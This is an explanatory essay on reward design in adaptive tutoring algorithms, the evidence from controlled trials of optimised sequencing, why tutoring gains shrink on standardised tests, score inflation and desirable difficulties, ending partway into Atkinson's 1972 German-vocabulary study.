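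*Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (Castleman, Macar and Salleb-Aouissi, 2024) accounts for forgetting with a model of memory that raises the weight of a previously learned activity as the student's memory of it fades. Some of the paper's other changes show how easily a small adjustment can alter what a reward measures. For example, it scores any missing earlier answers as wrong. With a window of eight, a student who already knew the material and got the first four questions right would earn the highest possible reward, 1, without learning anything.

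They also multiply the score for a right answer by a factor that rises with the question's difficulty, from about 0.62 for the easiest questions to 1.38 for the hardest. A student who correctly answered four of the easiest questions and then four of the hardest would produce a reward of 0.76, even if their knowledge hadn't changed. The algorithm limits this problem by no longer selecting a concept once the student's average score on it is high enough. Castleman and colleagues tested the system only on simulated students. Random selection did better at first, but the bandits later overtook it.

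Clement and colleagues tested ZPDES and a second algorithm, which keeps an estimate of each child's skills, in classrooms with 400 children across 11 schools. They compared both with a fixed sequence that an expert in teaching design had created and tested in earlier studies. They ruled out random exercises as a comparison because these led to too many errors and disruptive changes that teachers wouldn't accept. The algorithms' learning results were comparable to those of the expert's sequence and in some cases better. This is a respectable result against a strong baseline, since ZPDES uses so little information about arithmetic or children. The evidence for personalisation is modest, though, because a good sequence that was the same for every child often did about as well.

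### Policies follow their reward

Other researchers have rewarded different things, and the algorithms have generally delivered what they were rewarded for. In 2000, Joseph Beck and co-workers trained a policy for an arithmetic tutor to minimise the time students spent on each problem, and the time fell. Students may have been learning faster, or the policy may have been choosing quicker problems, and time per problem alone can't show which.

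In 2014, Travis Mandel and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the number of levels players completed in an educational mathematics game. It beat a random order and one designed by an expert. This is a success for a designer who mainly wants to keep players from quitting, but the number of completed levels doesn't show how much mathematics they learned.

A 2026 simulation illustrates the mechanism. An agent could teach, review or quiz a simulated student who never forgot anything. It earned 1 point for each correct quiz answer and 500 when the student reached mastery, and lost 1 point for every step. The student reached mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for the baseline. The agent also came to favour quizzes, which made up 36% to 39% of its choices, while teaching and review each made up less than a third.

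The way the reward is calculated helps explain this. The agent loses a point for each teaching step or quiz question, but a correct quiz answer earns the point back, for a net score of zero. Every route to mastery earns the same 500 points, so they can't make the agent prefer one successful route to another. Review also does little for a student who doesn't forget. The drift toward quizzes was small, and quizzes aren't bad teaching in themselves, but the agent's choice didn't depend on whether a person would remember the material in a month.

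Some rewards are closer to what a school wants. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* lists two: the change in a model's estimate of what the student knows, which Subramanian and Mostow used, and the student's grade on the next exam, which Lan and Baraniuk used. The model's estimate is available after every answer but is only as good as the model. The exam grade is a real test result, but it arrives late, and the algorithm has only that one number for judging a long series of choices.

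Jonathan Bassen and co-workers used the difference between learners' test scores before and after an online course as the reward, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*. Subtracting the first score makes it easier to compare learners who start at different levels. It doesn't change which policy is best for a given learner, because the learner takes the first test before the policy has any effect. The reward still depends on a test given straight after instruction, so it has the same limits as any such test.

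It also leaves out learners who never reach the second test, so a policy that drove away struggling students could have a better average among the rest. Bassen's team therefore also measured the number of assignments and dropout. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020), they concluded that their policy compared favourably with two other strategies when all three measures were taken together.

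### Half a century of trials

In 2019, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the controlled experiments that had tested such policies on real people since the 1960s. One reason was that they had run two experiments in a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders, and neither had found a significant difference.

The record looks good at first glance. In 21 studies, at least one optimised policy did significantly better than every baseline, usually on a test after the lesson or on time to mastery. The effects were often 0.8 SD or more. In four more studies, only the weaker students benefited.

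The totals in the review don't agree. It counts 41 studies in 34 papers, but gives the total as 36 when it reports the 21 successes. The outcomes listed there add up to 40: the 21 successes, four studies that helped only weaker students, four with mixed results, ten with no significant difference, and one in which the baseline won. A later passage again covers 41 studies, 24 with favourable results and 17 without, though the 21 successes and the four that helped weaker students should make 25 favourable. The correct total is probably 41, and the 36 a mistake. The difference matters little, because 21 is just over half of 41 and 58% of 36.

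Success depended much more on what the policies were sequencing. Eleven of the 21 successes came from 14 studies of tasks such as foreign vocabulary, where learning the word for "chair" has little effect on learning the word for "table". This group includes Richard Atkinson's 1972 vocabulary experiment. Four more successes came from ten studies in which the algorithm chose the kind of activity, for instance whether a student should solve the next problem or read a worked solution. The remaining six involved laboratory tasks, such as guessing which numbers belong to a hidden category, or goals other than learning, as with Mandel's game levels.

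None of the 21 involved ordering topics that build on one another. Studies that did found mixed results or no significant difference. Yet most people would take "personalised curriculum" to mean this kind of ordering, and it is what matters for the student who needs division before equations.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill offer several explanations. Psychologists have studied memory for separate facts for more than a century, so researchers had good models of forgetting to build on. They had no comparable theory of when a student should move from number lines to adding fractions. When topics depend on one another, the student's state also depends on a long history of earlier work, and estimating its effects may take more data than a typical study can collect. Most of these studies also taught mathematics that the students were learning in class. The software controlled only part of their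 instruction, and many of them already knew some of the material.

The last explanation fits another pattern in the review. Of 15 classroom studies, only three found an optimised policy significantly better than the baselines, and four more found a benefit for weaker students. Laboratory studies often taught something entirely new in a single session, where the policy controlled everything the student saw.

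The results also depended on what the new policy was compared with. Of the 24 favourable studies, 17 (71%) compared it only with a random order or with other optimised policies that nobody had shown to work well. Of the 17 other studies, six (35%) did so. In a few experiments, the comparison policy was designed to teach badly by minimising the reward. Outperforming such a policy shows that order matters, but not that the algorithm is better than a competent teacher's plan.

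A random order isn't always a weak baseline. It spaces out vocabulary fairly evenly, and when it mixes worked solutions with problems, students benefit from both. But researchers already knew that beginners learn more from worked solutions and experienced students learn more from solving problems. A simple rule based on that finding would have been a fairer comparison than a random order, and most of the studies of activity types didn't include one.

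#### Predictions from a single model

Several of the failures had looked promising in advance. Researchers had fitted a model of student learning to old data, found the policy that did best in it, and used the same model to predict how much students would gain. In at least three such projects, including one by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, the model overestimated the gains.

This is Goodhart's law applied to a simulation. Every model is wrong about something, and a search for the policy with the highest predicted score favours policies that benefit from the model's errors. If a model exaggerates how much students learn from long word problems, the best policy in the simulation will assign many of them. More data on the same kind of students won't necessarily help, because the form of the model may be wrong as well as its parameter estimates.

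The three reviewers had earlier proposed a check called the robust evaluation matrix. Researchers fit several plausible models to the same data and simulate every candidate policy under each one. Suppose one model predicts an average test score of 9 for a new policy and 7 for the textbook order, while another predicts 6 and 7. Researchers using only the first model would choose the new policy, but the second model's predictions give them good reason to doubt that choice.

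They used this method to select the policy for their second fractions experiment. Several models predicted that the policy would beat the baseline, but students' test scores showed no significant difference. The researchers later found that these students were very different from those in the earlier data, and that the problems came in a very different order. All the models had been trained on the same unrepresentative data, so their matching predictions were weaker evidence than they seemed.

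### The Taipei trial

In a larger classroom experiment in 2025, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned individual students at ten Taipei high schools to one of two versions of a five-month Python programming course. Everyone had the same lectures, practice software and AI chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. One group worked through a fixed sequence of problems in each module, from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other group.

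That is a better test than most of those in the 2019 review, because the algorithm was compared with a sequence that many teachers would use, and the order of problems was the only intended difference. The algorithm's task was narrower than planning a curriculum, since the modules came in a fixed order and it chose among four levels of difficulty. Students in both groups had to complete at least two problems at each of the three harder levels in every module.

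#### How the algorithm worked

Beginners rarely write a working program at the first attempt, often because of a missing bracket, so the usual record of right and wrong answers was little use here. From that record, Bayesian knowledge tracing would have estimated that no one was learning. The software instead used a language model to assess the students' work. The model estimated how many serious attempts each student had needed, ignoring edits that changed only the spacing. It also rated students' conversations with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking what a line of code did than for asking for the answer.

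From this evidence, the software estimated three numbers for each student in each module: how well the student performed at the start, the highest level the student could reach by doing all the problems, and how quickly the student improved. Chung and colleagues used a particle filter because there is no simple formula for updating estimates of three continuous quantities. The filter keeps a collection of guesses, each a set of the three numbers, and gives more weight to those that best predict what the student does.

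Suppose the filter has only two guesses about a student, fast learner and slow learner, and gives them equal weight. The student solves a hard problem after two serious attempts, which a fast learner would do 60% of the time and a slow learner 20%. The weight on "fast" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The real filter does the same calculation with many more guesses. Its starting guesses came from a survey and the student's work in earlier modules, interpreted with data from a pilot study the previous summer.

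To choose a problem, the algorithm sampled many possible sequences of difficulty levels, such as medium, hard, hard, and simulated how each would affect the student. It selected the sequence with the highest predicted performance but assigned only the first problem. After the student responded, it updated its guesses and planned again. Replanning after every problem limits the damage from a bad prediction, because each plan determines only one problem.

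The reward was therefore a model's prediction of performance, the sort of proxy that had misled earlier researchers. The students' final exam provided an independent check.

#### What students could do on paper

Students took the exam in person, on paper and without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Those who had practised with the adaptive sequence scored 0.156 SD higher than the others, or 0.150 SD after adjustment for their backgrounds and schools. The adjusted figure has a standard error of 0.067, so the effect is probably real, but values from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD are compatible with the data.

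Chung and colleagues convert 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling by dividing it by the 0.2 to 0.3 SD that students in high-performing school systems gain in a year. Those yearly gains are in general skills, which change slowly in teenagers. A beginner who took Python for a full year would surely improve by much more than 0.3 SD on a Python exam, so the conversion makes the effect sound larger than it is.

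The averages conceal a difference between groups:

| Students | Effect on exam score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD | 0.012 |
| Students with earlier Python skills | 0.008 SD | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD | 0.752 |

The pattern resembles the earlier studies in which only weaker students benefited, and a fixed sequence would plausibly suit beginners least. But a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14 SD for the gap of about 0.21 SD between beginners and experienced students, so chance could account for much of it. Chung and colleagues report that regressions comparing the groups directly gave consistent results.

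The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled in the course. The other 277, about a quarter, include students who dropped out, students flagged for cheating, and some whose version of the programme wasn't comparable with the standard one. Chung and colleagues had registered their exclusion criteria in advance and found no significant difference in dropout between the two groups, which makes serious bias less likely. Still, random assignment guarantees similar groups only at the start. If the adaptive sequence kept some struggling students in the course and discouraged others, the two groups could have similar dropout rates but differ in which students remained, and that could matter for an effect as small as 0.15 SD.

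#### Why it might have worked

The two groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, so extra exercises can't explain the gain. But students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, and a language model rated their conversations with the chatbot as more productive. Chung and colleagues argue that these students did better because they were more engaged.

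They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. They estimated how much the adaptive sequence increased time on the platform, and how much higher students scored on the exam when they spent more time there. Combining the two estimates gave an indirect effect of 0.185 SD through time. The same calculation for the number of attempts gave 0.149 SD. In both cases, the remaining effect was close to zero.

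Random assignment supports only the first half of that calculation, because nobody assigned students to spend more or less time on the platform. Those who spent longer may have been more interested in programming or had more support at home, and would have done better on the exam anyway. Some of the effect attributed to time would then be due to these differences. Adjusting for students' backgrounds helps only with the differences that the researchers measured. They say the estimates aren't necessarily causal, and calculate that moderate unmeasured confounding would remove the indirect effect.

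The two results also can't both be right as estimates of separate causes, because they add up to 0.334 SD, more than twice the whole effect. Students who make more attempts also spend more time, so the two figures largely measure the same thing.

A simpler explanation is that the adaptive sequence gave students harder problems on average, and harder problems take more time and more attempts. Chung and colleagues reject this explanation because of their pilot study, in which they assigned difficulty at random. In that study, harder problems had no significant overall relationship with exam scores and seemed to help only students who already knew some Python. But the analysis included only 28 students, too few to rule out a useful effect. A third group, with a fixed sequence as hard on average as the adaptive one, would have shown whether students gained from personalisation or just from more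 difficult practice.

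## Why tutoring gains shrink on standardised tests

The Taipei exam covered the Python course that students had just taken. Researchers usually find smaller gains when they judge tutoring software by tests written for other purposes, such as a state mathematics exam. In Kulik and Fletcher's review of 50 evaluations, the type of test was more strongly linked to the size of the effect than any other study feature they compared.

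### Fifty evaluations, two kinds of test

Kulik and Fletcher began with about 550 reports. They kept those that compared an intelligent tutoring system with ordinary teaching, used groups that were similar at the start, and gave both groups the same test. They dropped any evaluation whose test reused questions from the teaching materials. The remaining 50 evaluations covered programmes lasting from under an hour to 48 weeks. Tutored students did better in 46 of them, and the median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile.

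A local test here is one that the developers or evaluators of a tutor write themselves, close to what it teaches. A standardised test is a district, state, national or published test that other people wrote independently. The average effect depended heavily on which kind the evaluators used:

| Test | Evaluations | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 SD |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 SD |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 SD |

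For these averages, Kulik and Fletcher replaced the two highest and two lowest results with less extreme values. The highest was 3.18 SD, from a Navy course for computer technicians with only 24 students.

An effect of 0.13 SD moves an average student to about the 55th percentile. That is much smaller than 0.73 SD, but about twice the average of 0.06 SD in the large education trials that Kraft cites.

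The difference between local and standardised tests also explains why reviewers of Cognitive Tutor contradicted one another for years. Early reviewers reported gains of about 1 SD, and later ones found little or nothing. Kulik and Fletcher point out that the early reviewers relied entirely on local tests and the later ones entirely on standardised tests. In the 15 Cognitive Tutor evaluations they collected, the median effect was 0.86 SD on local tests and 0.16 SD on standardised ones.

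### What else differs between the studies

Nobody assigned these evaluations to one kind of test or the other. Researchers mostly used standardised tests in large studies of a single product, Cognitive Tutor Algebra, in American schools. They used local tests in smaller studies, many of them in colleges. Each of those features goes with a different average effect:

| Feature | Smaller effects | Larger effects |
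|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.30 SD with more than 250 | 0.78 SD with 80 or fewer |
| Level | 0.44 SD in schools | 0.75 SD after school age |
| Subject | 0.40 SD in mathematics | 0.72 SD in other subjects |
| Tutor | 0.45 SD with Cognitive Tutor | 0.68 SD with others |

Test type has a correlation of about 0.6 with each of sample size, subject and level. The drop from 0.73 to 0.13 SD could therefore come partly from the tests and partly from these other factors.

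When Kulik and Fletcher analysed each kind of test separately, none of the other features was significantly related to the size of the effect. This is limited evidence, because only nine evaluations used standardised tests, too few to reveal any but a very strong pattern. Their figures for school mathematics alone are more useful. The average effect was 0.72 SD in seven evaluations with local tests and 0.10 SD in eight with standardised tests. Differences in subject and educational level can't explain that gap, but differences in study size might.

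The most informative evaluations are the three that used both kinds of test. All three studied early versions of Cognitive Tutor around Pittsburgh:

| Students | Local test | Standardised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-grade algebra, 1993–94 | 0.99 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Seventh-grade pre-algebra, 2000–01 | 0.71 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Eighth-grade pre-algebra, 2001–02 | 0.28 SD | 0.13 SD |

The software, subject and schools were the same within each row, but the gap between the two kinds of test remains. It averages 0.44 SD, compared with 0.60 SD in the whole review. This rough comparison suggests that the tests themselves account for most of the difference. However, three evaluations are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the tutored group in one of them had only ten students.

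### The same learning on two tests

Such a gap can come from the tests even if nothing is wrong with the learning. Suppose a tutor raises students' success on the skills it teaches from 50% to 70% and has no effect on anything else. A local test has 20 questions, all on those skills, so the average score rises from 10 to 14. A broad standardised test has 40 questions, but only six are on those skills. The average on those six rises from 3 to 4.2, so the average total score rises by 1.2.

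If scores have a standard deviation of 5 on the local test and 8 on the broad one, the effects are 0.80 SD and 0.15 SD. These are close to the averages Kulik and Fletcher found, although the students learned the same thing in both cases. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the gains on local tests didn't reflect real learning.

A small effect on the broad test doesn't prove that the tutoring gains were sound, either. Suppose half the improvement came from students getting used to how the tutor sets out its problems. Their success on the six questions would then rise only to 60%, and the effect on the broad test would be about 0.08 SD instead of 0.15 SD. It would take a trial with several thousand students to distinguish those two effects.

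Comparing the tutored and untutored groups on the six relevant questions alone would be far more efficient. If the skills carry over, success on those questions should rise by about 20 percentage points, as it did on the local test. A rise of three points would mean that the local test had mostly measured something tied to the tutor. The other 34 questions are worth checking separately, because a drop there would show that the tutor had taken time away from other topics.

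*The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, by Sales, Prihar and colleagues, analyses a trial of ASSISTments in Maine. The trial randomly assigned 45 middle schools either to use the software for seventh-grade mathematics homework or to carry on as before. After two years, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a published test. Sales and colleagues matched 32 of the test's questions to problems that students had worked on in the software. They expected the largest gains on the topics that students had practised most, but found little or no relationship between practice and gains.

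That result is mildly surprising if coverage explains the whole gap. But the matching relied on judgement and was prone to error, as Sales and colleagues say. Getting better at one part of mathematics also tends to help with others.

A study in Miami better supports the coverage explanation. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a 2013 review of school mathematics, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper report that Cognitive Tutor students there beat their peers by 0.22 SD on an algebra exam but by only 0.02 SD on the statewide test. Kulik and Fletcher class the algebra exam as standardised too, so both were outside tests, and the developers' choice of questions can't explain the difference.

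### Familiar problems and answer formats

Local tests may also overstate a tutor's effect because they resemble the tutor. Kulik and Fletcher excluded tests that reused the tutor's own questions, but a test can have new questions and still use the same wording, layout and types of problem. Some of what students learn from a tutor is useless anywhere else, as with the Lisp students who had learned to follow the on-screen skill display.

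Test format could also reduce the measured gains. In the Cognitive Tutor evaluations, the local tests asked students to solve problems, while the standardised tests were multiple choice. Kulik and Fletcher argue that the software taught problem solving, whereas the standardised tests mostly required students to recognise a right answer. Across all the evaluations they reviewed, the average gain was 0.84 SD when students had to produce every answer and 0.53 SD when all the questions were multiple choice or similar.

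The local tests may exaggerate what students learned, or the standardised tests may miss some of it. Either would produce the same gap, so to tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a test that requires problem solving but is written by someone who has never seen the tutor.

### A large trial in ordinary schools

Effects may also be smaller in large studies because teachers use the software less well. Kulik and Fletcher found four evaluations in which the same tutor had both stronger and weaker results. In a geometry study, students of a teacher with experience of such software gained 0.96 SD, while students of two newcomers did 0.23 SD worse than the comparison group. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helping students who were stuck and setting extra questions for those who weren't. The newcomers treated the software as a substitute teacher and graded papers.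 In Hamburg, a programming tutor had an effect of 0.01 SD on a day when it took up to a minute to respond, and 0.31 SD on a day when it worked properly. At the US Naval Academy, the effect of the physics tutor Andes rose from 0.21 SD in its first year to an average of 0.57 SD in later years, after its designers fixed bugs and added problems.

The fourth evaluation is the largest trial of any tutoring system in the review. Between 2007 and 2010, John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I with nearly 20,000 students in 70 high schools and 76 middle schools. They paired similar schools and randomly assigned one in each pair to the new course, while the other kept its usual course.

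The trial tested a whole curriculum, not just software. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), the recommended week was two days on the computer and three days of lessons with a teacher and a textbook. Teachers got four days of training. The researchers told Education Week (2013) that they gave schools "no special support" beyond that, so that other schools could expect similar results.

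Each school took part for two years, with new algebra students in the second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | Slightly negative, not significant | About 0.2 SD, significant |
| Middle schools | Close to zero, not significant | About 0.2 SD, not significant |

The significance levels for year 2 come from the Institute of Education Sciences' official summary, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, which suggests that the middle-school sample may have been too small. The What Works Clearinghouse, which vets education research, lists neither year's high-school result as significant. It gives no reason, but the second-year result is probably close enough to the threshold that a different method of analysis could make it non-significant.

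Kulik and Fletcher put the effect at −0.06 SD in the first year and 0.20 SD in the second. The exam can't be the cause of the change, since students took the same kind in both years. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the 0.26 SD increase, which is twice the average effect they found on standardised tests, to teachers' experience. Poor use of the software in its first year could therefore account for a good part of the weak results in large trials.

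Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analysed the trial's computer logs and found that students often moved on from a section without mastering it, contrary to the software's rules. This happened more in the second year, when the effect was larger, so better use of the software didn't mean following its rules more closely. Perhaps teachers had learned when to override the software and move a class along to cover more of the exam syllabus, but the logs can't show whether they did.

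Kulik and Fletcher counted only the second-year result in their main average because they excluded poor implementations. This barely changes the average, but the choice is questionable because every school that adopts new software has a first year with it, and a buyer would want to know both years' results.

Sales and colleagues estimated the effect on each of the exam's 32 multiple-choice questions, which included nine on functions and graphs and four on geometry. In the first year, high-school students using Cognitive Tutor did worse than the others on several questions about manipulating algebraic expressions and on one about the side of a triangle. In the second year these deficits disappeared, and the students did better on questions about the graphs of functions. Middle-school effects varied more widely. For a student with an even chance of getting a question right, the effects on two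 questions typically differed by about 7.5 percentage points. The near-zero average therefore combined real gains on some topics with real losses on others, as one would expect when a new course emphasises different things.

### Reviews that disagree

The most recent large review is more favourable to tutoring. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, considered only rigorous studies in American schools from 2011 to 2021. They found 18, all randomised, with 77 effect sizes for 11 tutors. The average effect was 0.271 SD overall, 0.200 SD on standardised tests and 0.483 SD on tests written by researchers.

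The gap is in the usual direction, but the second figure is so imprecise that the true value could lie anywhere from −0.15 to 1.12 SD. Thirty-nine of the 77 effects also come from a single reading comprehension tutor, so the average is a poor guide to how algebra software performs.

Leite and colleagues found a clearer difference by when students were tested. Effects averaged 0.460 SD on tests given immediately after the programme and 0.155 SD on tests at the end of the school year. Effects for the reading tutor alone followed the same pattern, at 0.752 SD immediately and 0.343 SD at the end of the year. When they ranked study features by how well each predicted effect size, immediate testing was among the top five, and the type of test was not.

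Timing may also explain part of the gap. Researchers can give their own test on the last day of a programme, while schools tend to give standardised tests at the end of the year. By then, the tutored students may have forgotten some of what they learned, or the other students may have caught up. Researchers would have to give both kinds of test on both occasions to separate the effect of timing from that of test type.

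Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper are much less favourable, putting the average effect in school mathematics at between 0.01 and 0.09 SD. The effect was 0.19 SD on course grades, pass rates and tests written for the course, and 0.02 SD on standardised tests. That difference is statistically significant if we assume that every study estimates one common effect, but not if we assume that the true effect varies from study to study (p = 0.148). The second assumption is surely more realistic for such a mixed group of studies. Kulik and Fletcher object that the review includes programs that can't help students in the middle of a problem, and comparisons between groups that differed widely at the start.

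*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 107 effect sizes from more than 14,000 participants and found an average benefit of 0.42 SD over teacher-led classes. According to Leite and colleagues, the review found almost the same benefit with both kinds of test, 0.41 SD with one and 0.42 SD with the other.

Ma and colleagues accepted weaker study designs, which may have blurred a real difference. But all these reviews mostly compare the local tests in one set of studies with the standardised tests in another, so a gap can appear or vanish depending on which studies a reviewer includes. The three Pittsburgh evaluations and the Miami study avoid this problem, and all four found smaller effects on the broader or more independent test.

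### The dispute over mastery learning

Researchers had already had this argument about mastery learning in ordinary classrooms. Slavin's 1987 review, *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, covered school programmes of at least four weeks in which a whole class worked towards mastery together. It found "essentially no evidence" that these programmes raised standardised test scores, but generally positive, moderate effects on tests the experimenters had written.

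In 1990 Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns published a more favourable review, which also included college courses. Kulik and Fletcher give its averages as 0.57 SD on local tests and 0.29 SD on standardised ones. Both sides found that the benefit shrinks on standardised tests, but they disagreed about whether any worthwhile benefit remained.

Slavin's main worry was that a mastery class, which goes back over a topic until nearly everyone knows it, will cover fewer topics in a year. Suppose an ordinary class covers ten topics and answers 60% of questions right on each. A mastery class covers only eight, and gets 75% right on those and nothing on the other two. The mastery class scores 75% to the ordinary class's 60% on a test of the eight topics, but both score 60% on a test of all ten.

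Both tests are accurate. Here the broad test shows a real loss, whereas in the earlier example it only diluted a real benefit. Whether the mastery class is better off depends on how much the two missing topics matter. The trade may be good if next year's course builds on the first eight topics, but it probably isn't if students will need something from the missing two. A researcher who tests only what the mastery class covered won't detect the loss.

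### Score inflation and audit tests

The best evidence of test scores rising without a matching rise in learning comes from schools whose reputation or funding depends on a particular test. The findings above don't show this kind of score inflation, in which scores rise by more than students' command of the subject the test is supposed to represent.

A test can cover only a small part of a subject. Suppose a year's mathematics syllabus contains 400 skills, and the state exam tests the same 40 every year. Teachers notice and concentrate on those 40, and students' success rate on them rises from 50% to 70%. Exam scores rise by 20 percentage points, but success across the whole syllabus rises by only 2. The students have learned the 40 skills without cheating, but it would be a mistake to treat their exam scores as a measure of all 400.

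Researchers can detect this with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers haven't prepared students for. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, helped establish the method. In 1991 Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard reported on a large urban school district that had switched commercial tests in the 1980s. Third-grade mathematics scores immediately dropped by about half a school year, then climbed back over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of students, who scored about half a school year lower than students had when the district last used it.

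Scores on each test were higher while the district was using it. Unlike in most comparisons of tutoring tests, this pattern can't be explained by one test being narrower or harder than the other. The obvious explanation is that teachers had been preparing students for the current test, and that much of the benefit didn't carry over to a different test of the same subject.

Koretz and Sheila Barron found a larger discrepancy in Kentucky in the 1990s. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state's new test, but didn't rise at all on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but roughly four times as much on the state test. The economist Brian Jacob found something similar in Chicago after the city began using test results to hold students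 back and put schools on probation. Scores rose sharply on the city's test, with no comparable rise on a state test without those penalties.

Defenders of state testing reply that a state exam follows the state's curriculum and the federal test doesn't, so gains on the federal test should be smaller. This is the coverage argument again. It could explain why Kentucky's mathematics gains shrank, but it is much less convincing for reading, where a large improvement should raise scores at least a little on any reasonable test.

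Others suggest that students don't try hard on the federal test because it doesn't count. Low effort would lower scores every year, but it could hide an improvement only if students tried less and less over time.

Pressure to raise scores sometimes produces learning that an independent test can detect. Texas became the main case in this debate in 2000, when two teams at RAND published reports within months of each other. One team, led by David Grissmer, found that Texas had made some of the largest gains in the country on the federal test. The other, led by Stephen Klein, found far larger gains on the state's own test and warned against taking them at face value. Both findings can be true, because inflated scores can still reflect some real improvement.

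Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob later studied the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2002 law that made every state test its students and penalise schools with poor results. They measured the law's effect with the federal test, which schools had little reason to prepare for. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on that test by about 0.23 SD, but they found no evidence of a gain in reading.

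## Practice scores and performance without help

A state exam shows what students can do alone, but most of the data in a tutoring system comes from practice, when students can get hints and still remember the last explanation. A designer might still use practice scores as a rough guide, assuming that the better of two lessons will usually have the higher scores.

Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed many experiments in which this assumption fails. In their account, the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning. In such cases, a system that chose lessons by practice scores would choose the worse lesson, and more practice data wouldn't correct the mistake.

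### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork calls such conditions "desirable difficulties". One is spacing, or spreading practice over time. In one experiment, high-school students in a French course spent 30 minutes learning vocabulary, either all on one day or in ten-minute sessions on three successive days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test immediately afterwards. Four days later, the students who had spread out their study did 35% better.

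Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain such results by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. Practice scores mostly reflect retrieval strength. In their theory, recalling a word adds most to its storage strength when its retrieval strength has fallen. A student who waits a day before practising again will therefore make more mistakes but learn more from each correct answer.

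Mixing problem types also makes practice harder. A student who does ten problems in a row on the area of a circle knows which formula to use before reading the question. If the worksheet mixes circles, percentages and equations, the student has to choose a method each time, as in an exam. Self-testing is also harder than rereading. A student who rereads a page can repeat much of it a minute later, while one who tries to recall it with the book closed will leave gaps. But trying to recall the page strengthens the memory, and the student can see from the gaps what to study next.

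In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested mixed practice in ordinary classrooms. They randomized 54 seventh-grade classes, with 787 students, to assignments that either mixed problem types or mostly covered one type at a time. On a later unannounced test, the mixed-practice group got 61% right and the other group 38%, according to the Institute of Education Sciences. The effect was 0.83 SD (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97).

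The What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating for research design, but the researchers wrote the test, and effects on such tests tend to be large. A later study of mixed practice reported an effect of only 0.18 SD. Some of the benefit may not come from the mixing itself. Andy Matuschak points out in notes on the trial that mixed assignments also space out practice on each skill and give students more chances to test themselves. An earlier classroom study found a benefit even with problem types that students were unlikely to confuse, which suggests that practice in choosing a method doesn't fully explain the benefit.

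A difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it. The wheel-spinning students in algebra tutors made many errors and learned very little. A designer therefore can't fix a misleading practice score by rewarding errors, because a low score can come from either a well-spaced lesson or one that is too hard for the student.

### Atkinson's German nouns

*Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) compared four ways of choosing what a student should practise next. In four groups of 30, 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German studied 84 German nouns, divided into seven lists of 12. On each turn, the students looked at one list for about ten seconds, tried to translate one word from it, and then saw the right answer. The session lasted about two hours and had 336 turns, enough to practise each word four times on average. About a week later, everyone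 took a test on all 84 words.

The groups differed only in the method for choosing the word on each turn. One group got words in random order. Students in another chose their own words and were advised to pick ones they didn't yet know. For the other two groups, an algorithm chose the words using a mathematical model of memory. One version of the model treated all words as equally hard, and the other had separate estimates for each word.

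| How the next word was chosen | Rank during training | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1st | 38% |
| By the model, with all words equally hard | 2nd | 54% |
| By the student | 3rd | 58% |
| By the model, with separate estimates for each word | 4th | 79% |

The groups' ranking on the delayed test was the exact reverse of their ranking in training. Students given words in random order kept seeing ones they already knew, so they got more right during training. The other methods selected words the students hadn't mastered. The groups answered the same questions only on the delayed test, so Atkinson could tell little from their training scores about which group was learning most.

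#### Three rewards, three different words

The model puts each word in one of three states: permanent, temporary or unknown. A student knows a permanent word for good, knows a temporary word but may soon forget it, and can't translate an unknown word. Practising a word can move it towards the permanent state. A temporary word can become unknown again when the student gets another word wrong.

Atkinson wanted to maximise the number of words students would know a week later, and assumed that by then they would have forgotten every temporary word. So on each turn, the algorithm chose the word from the current list with the best chance of becoming permanent:

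chance of becoming permanent = P(temporary) × a + P(unknown) × b

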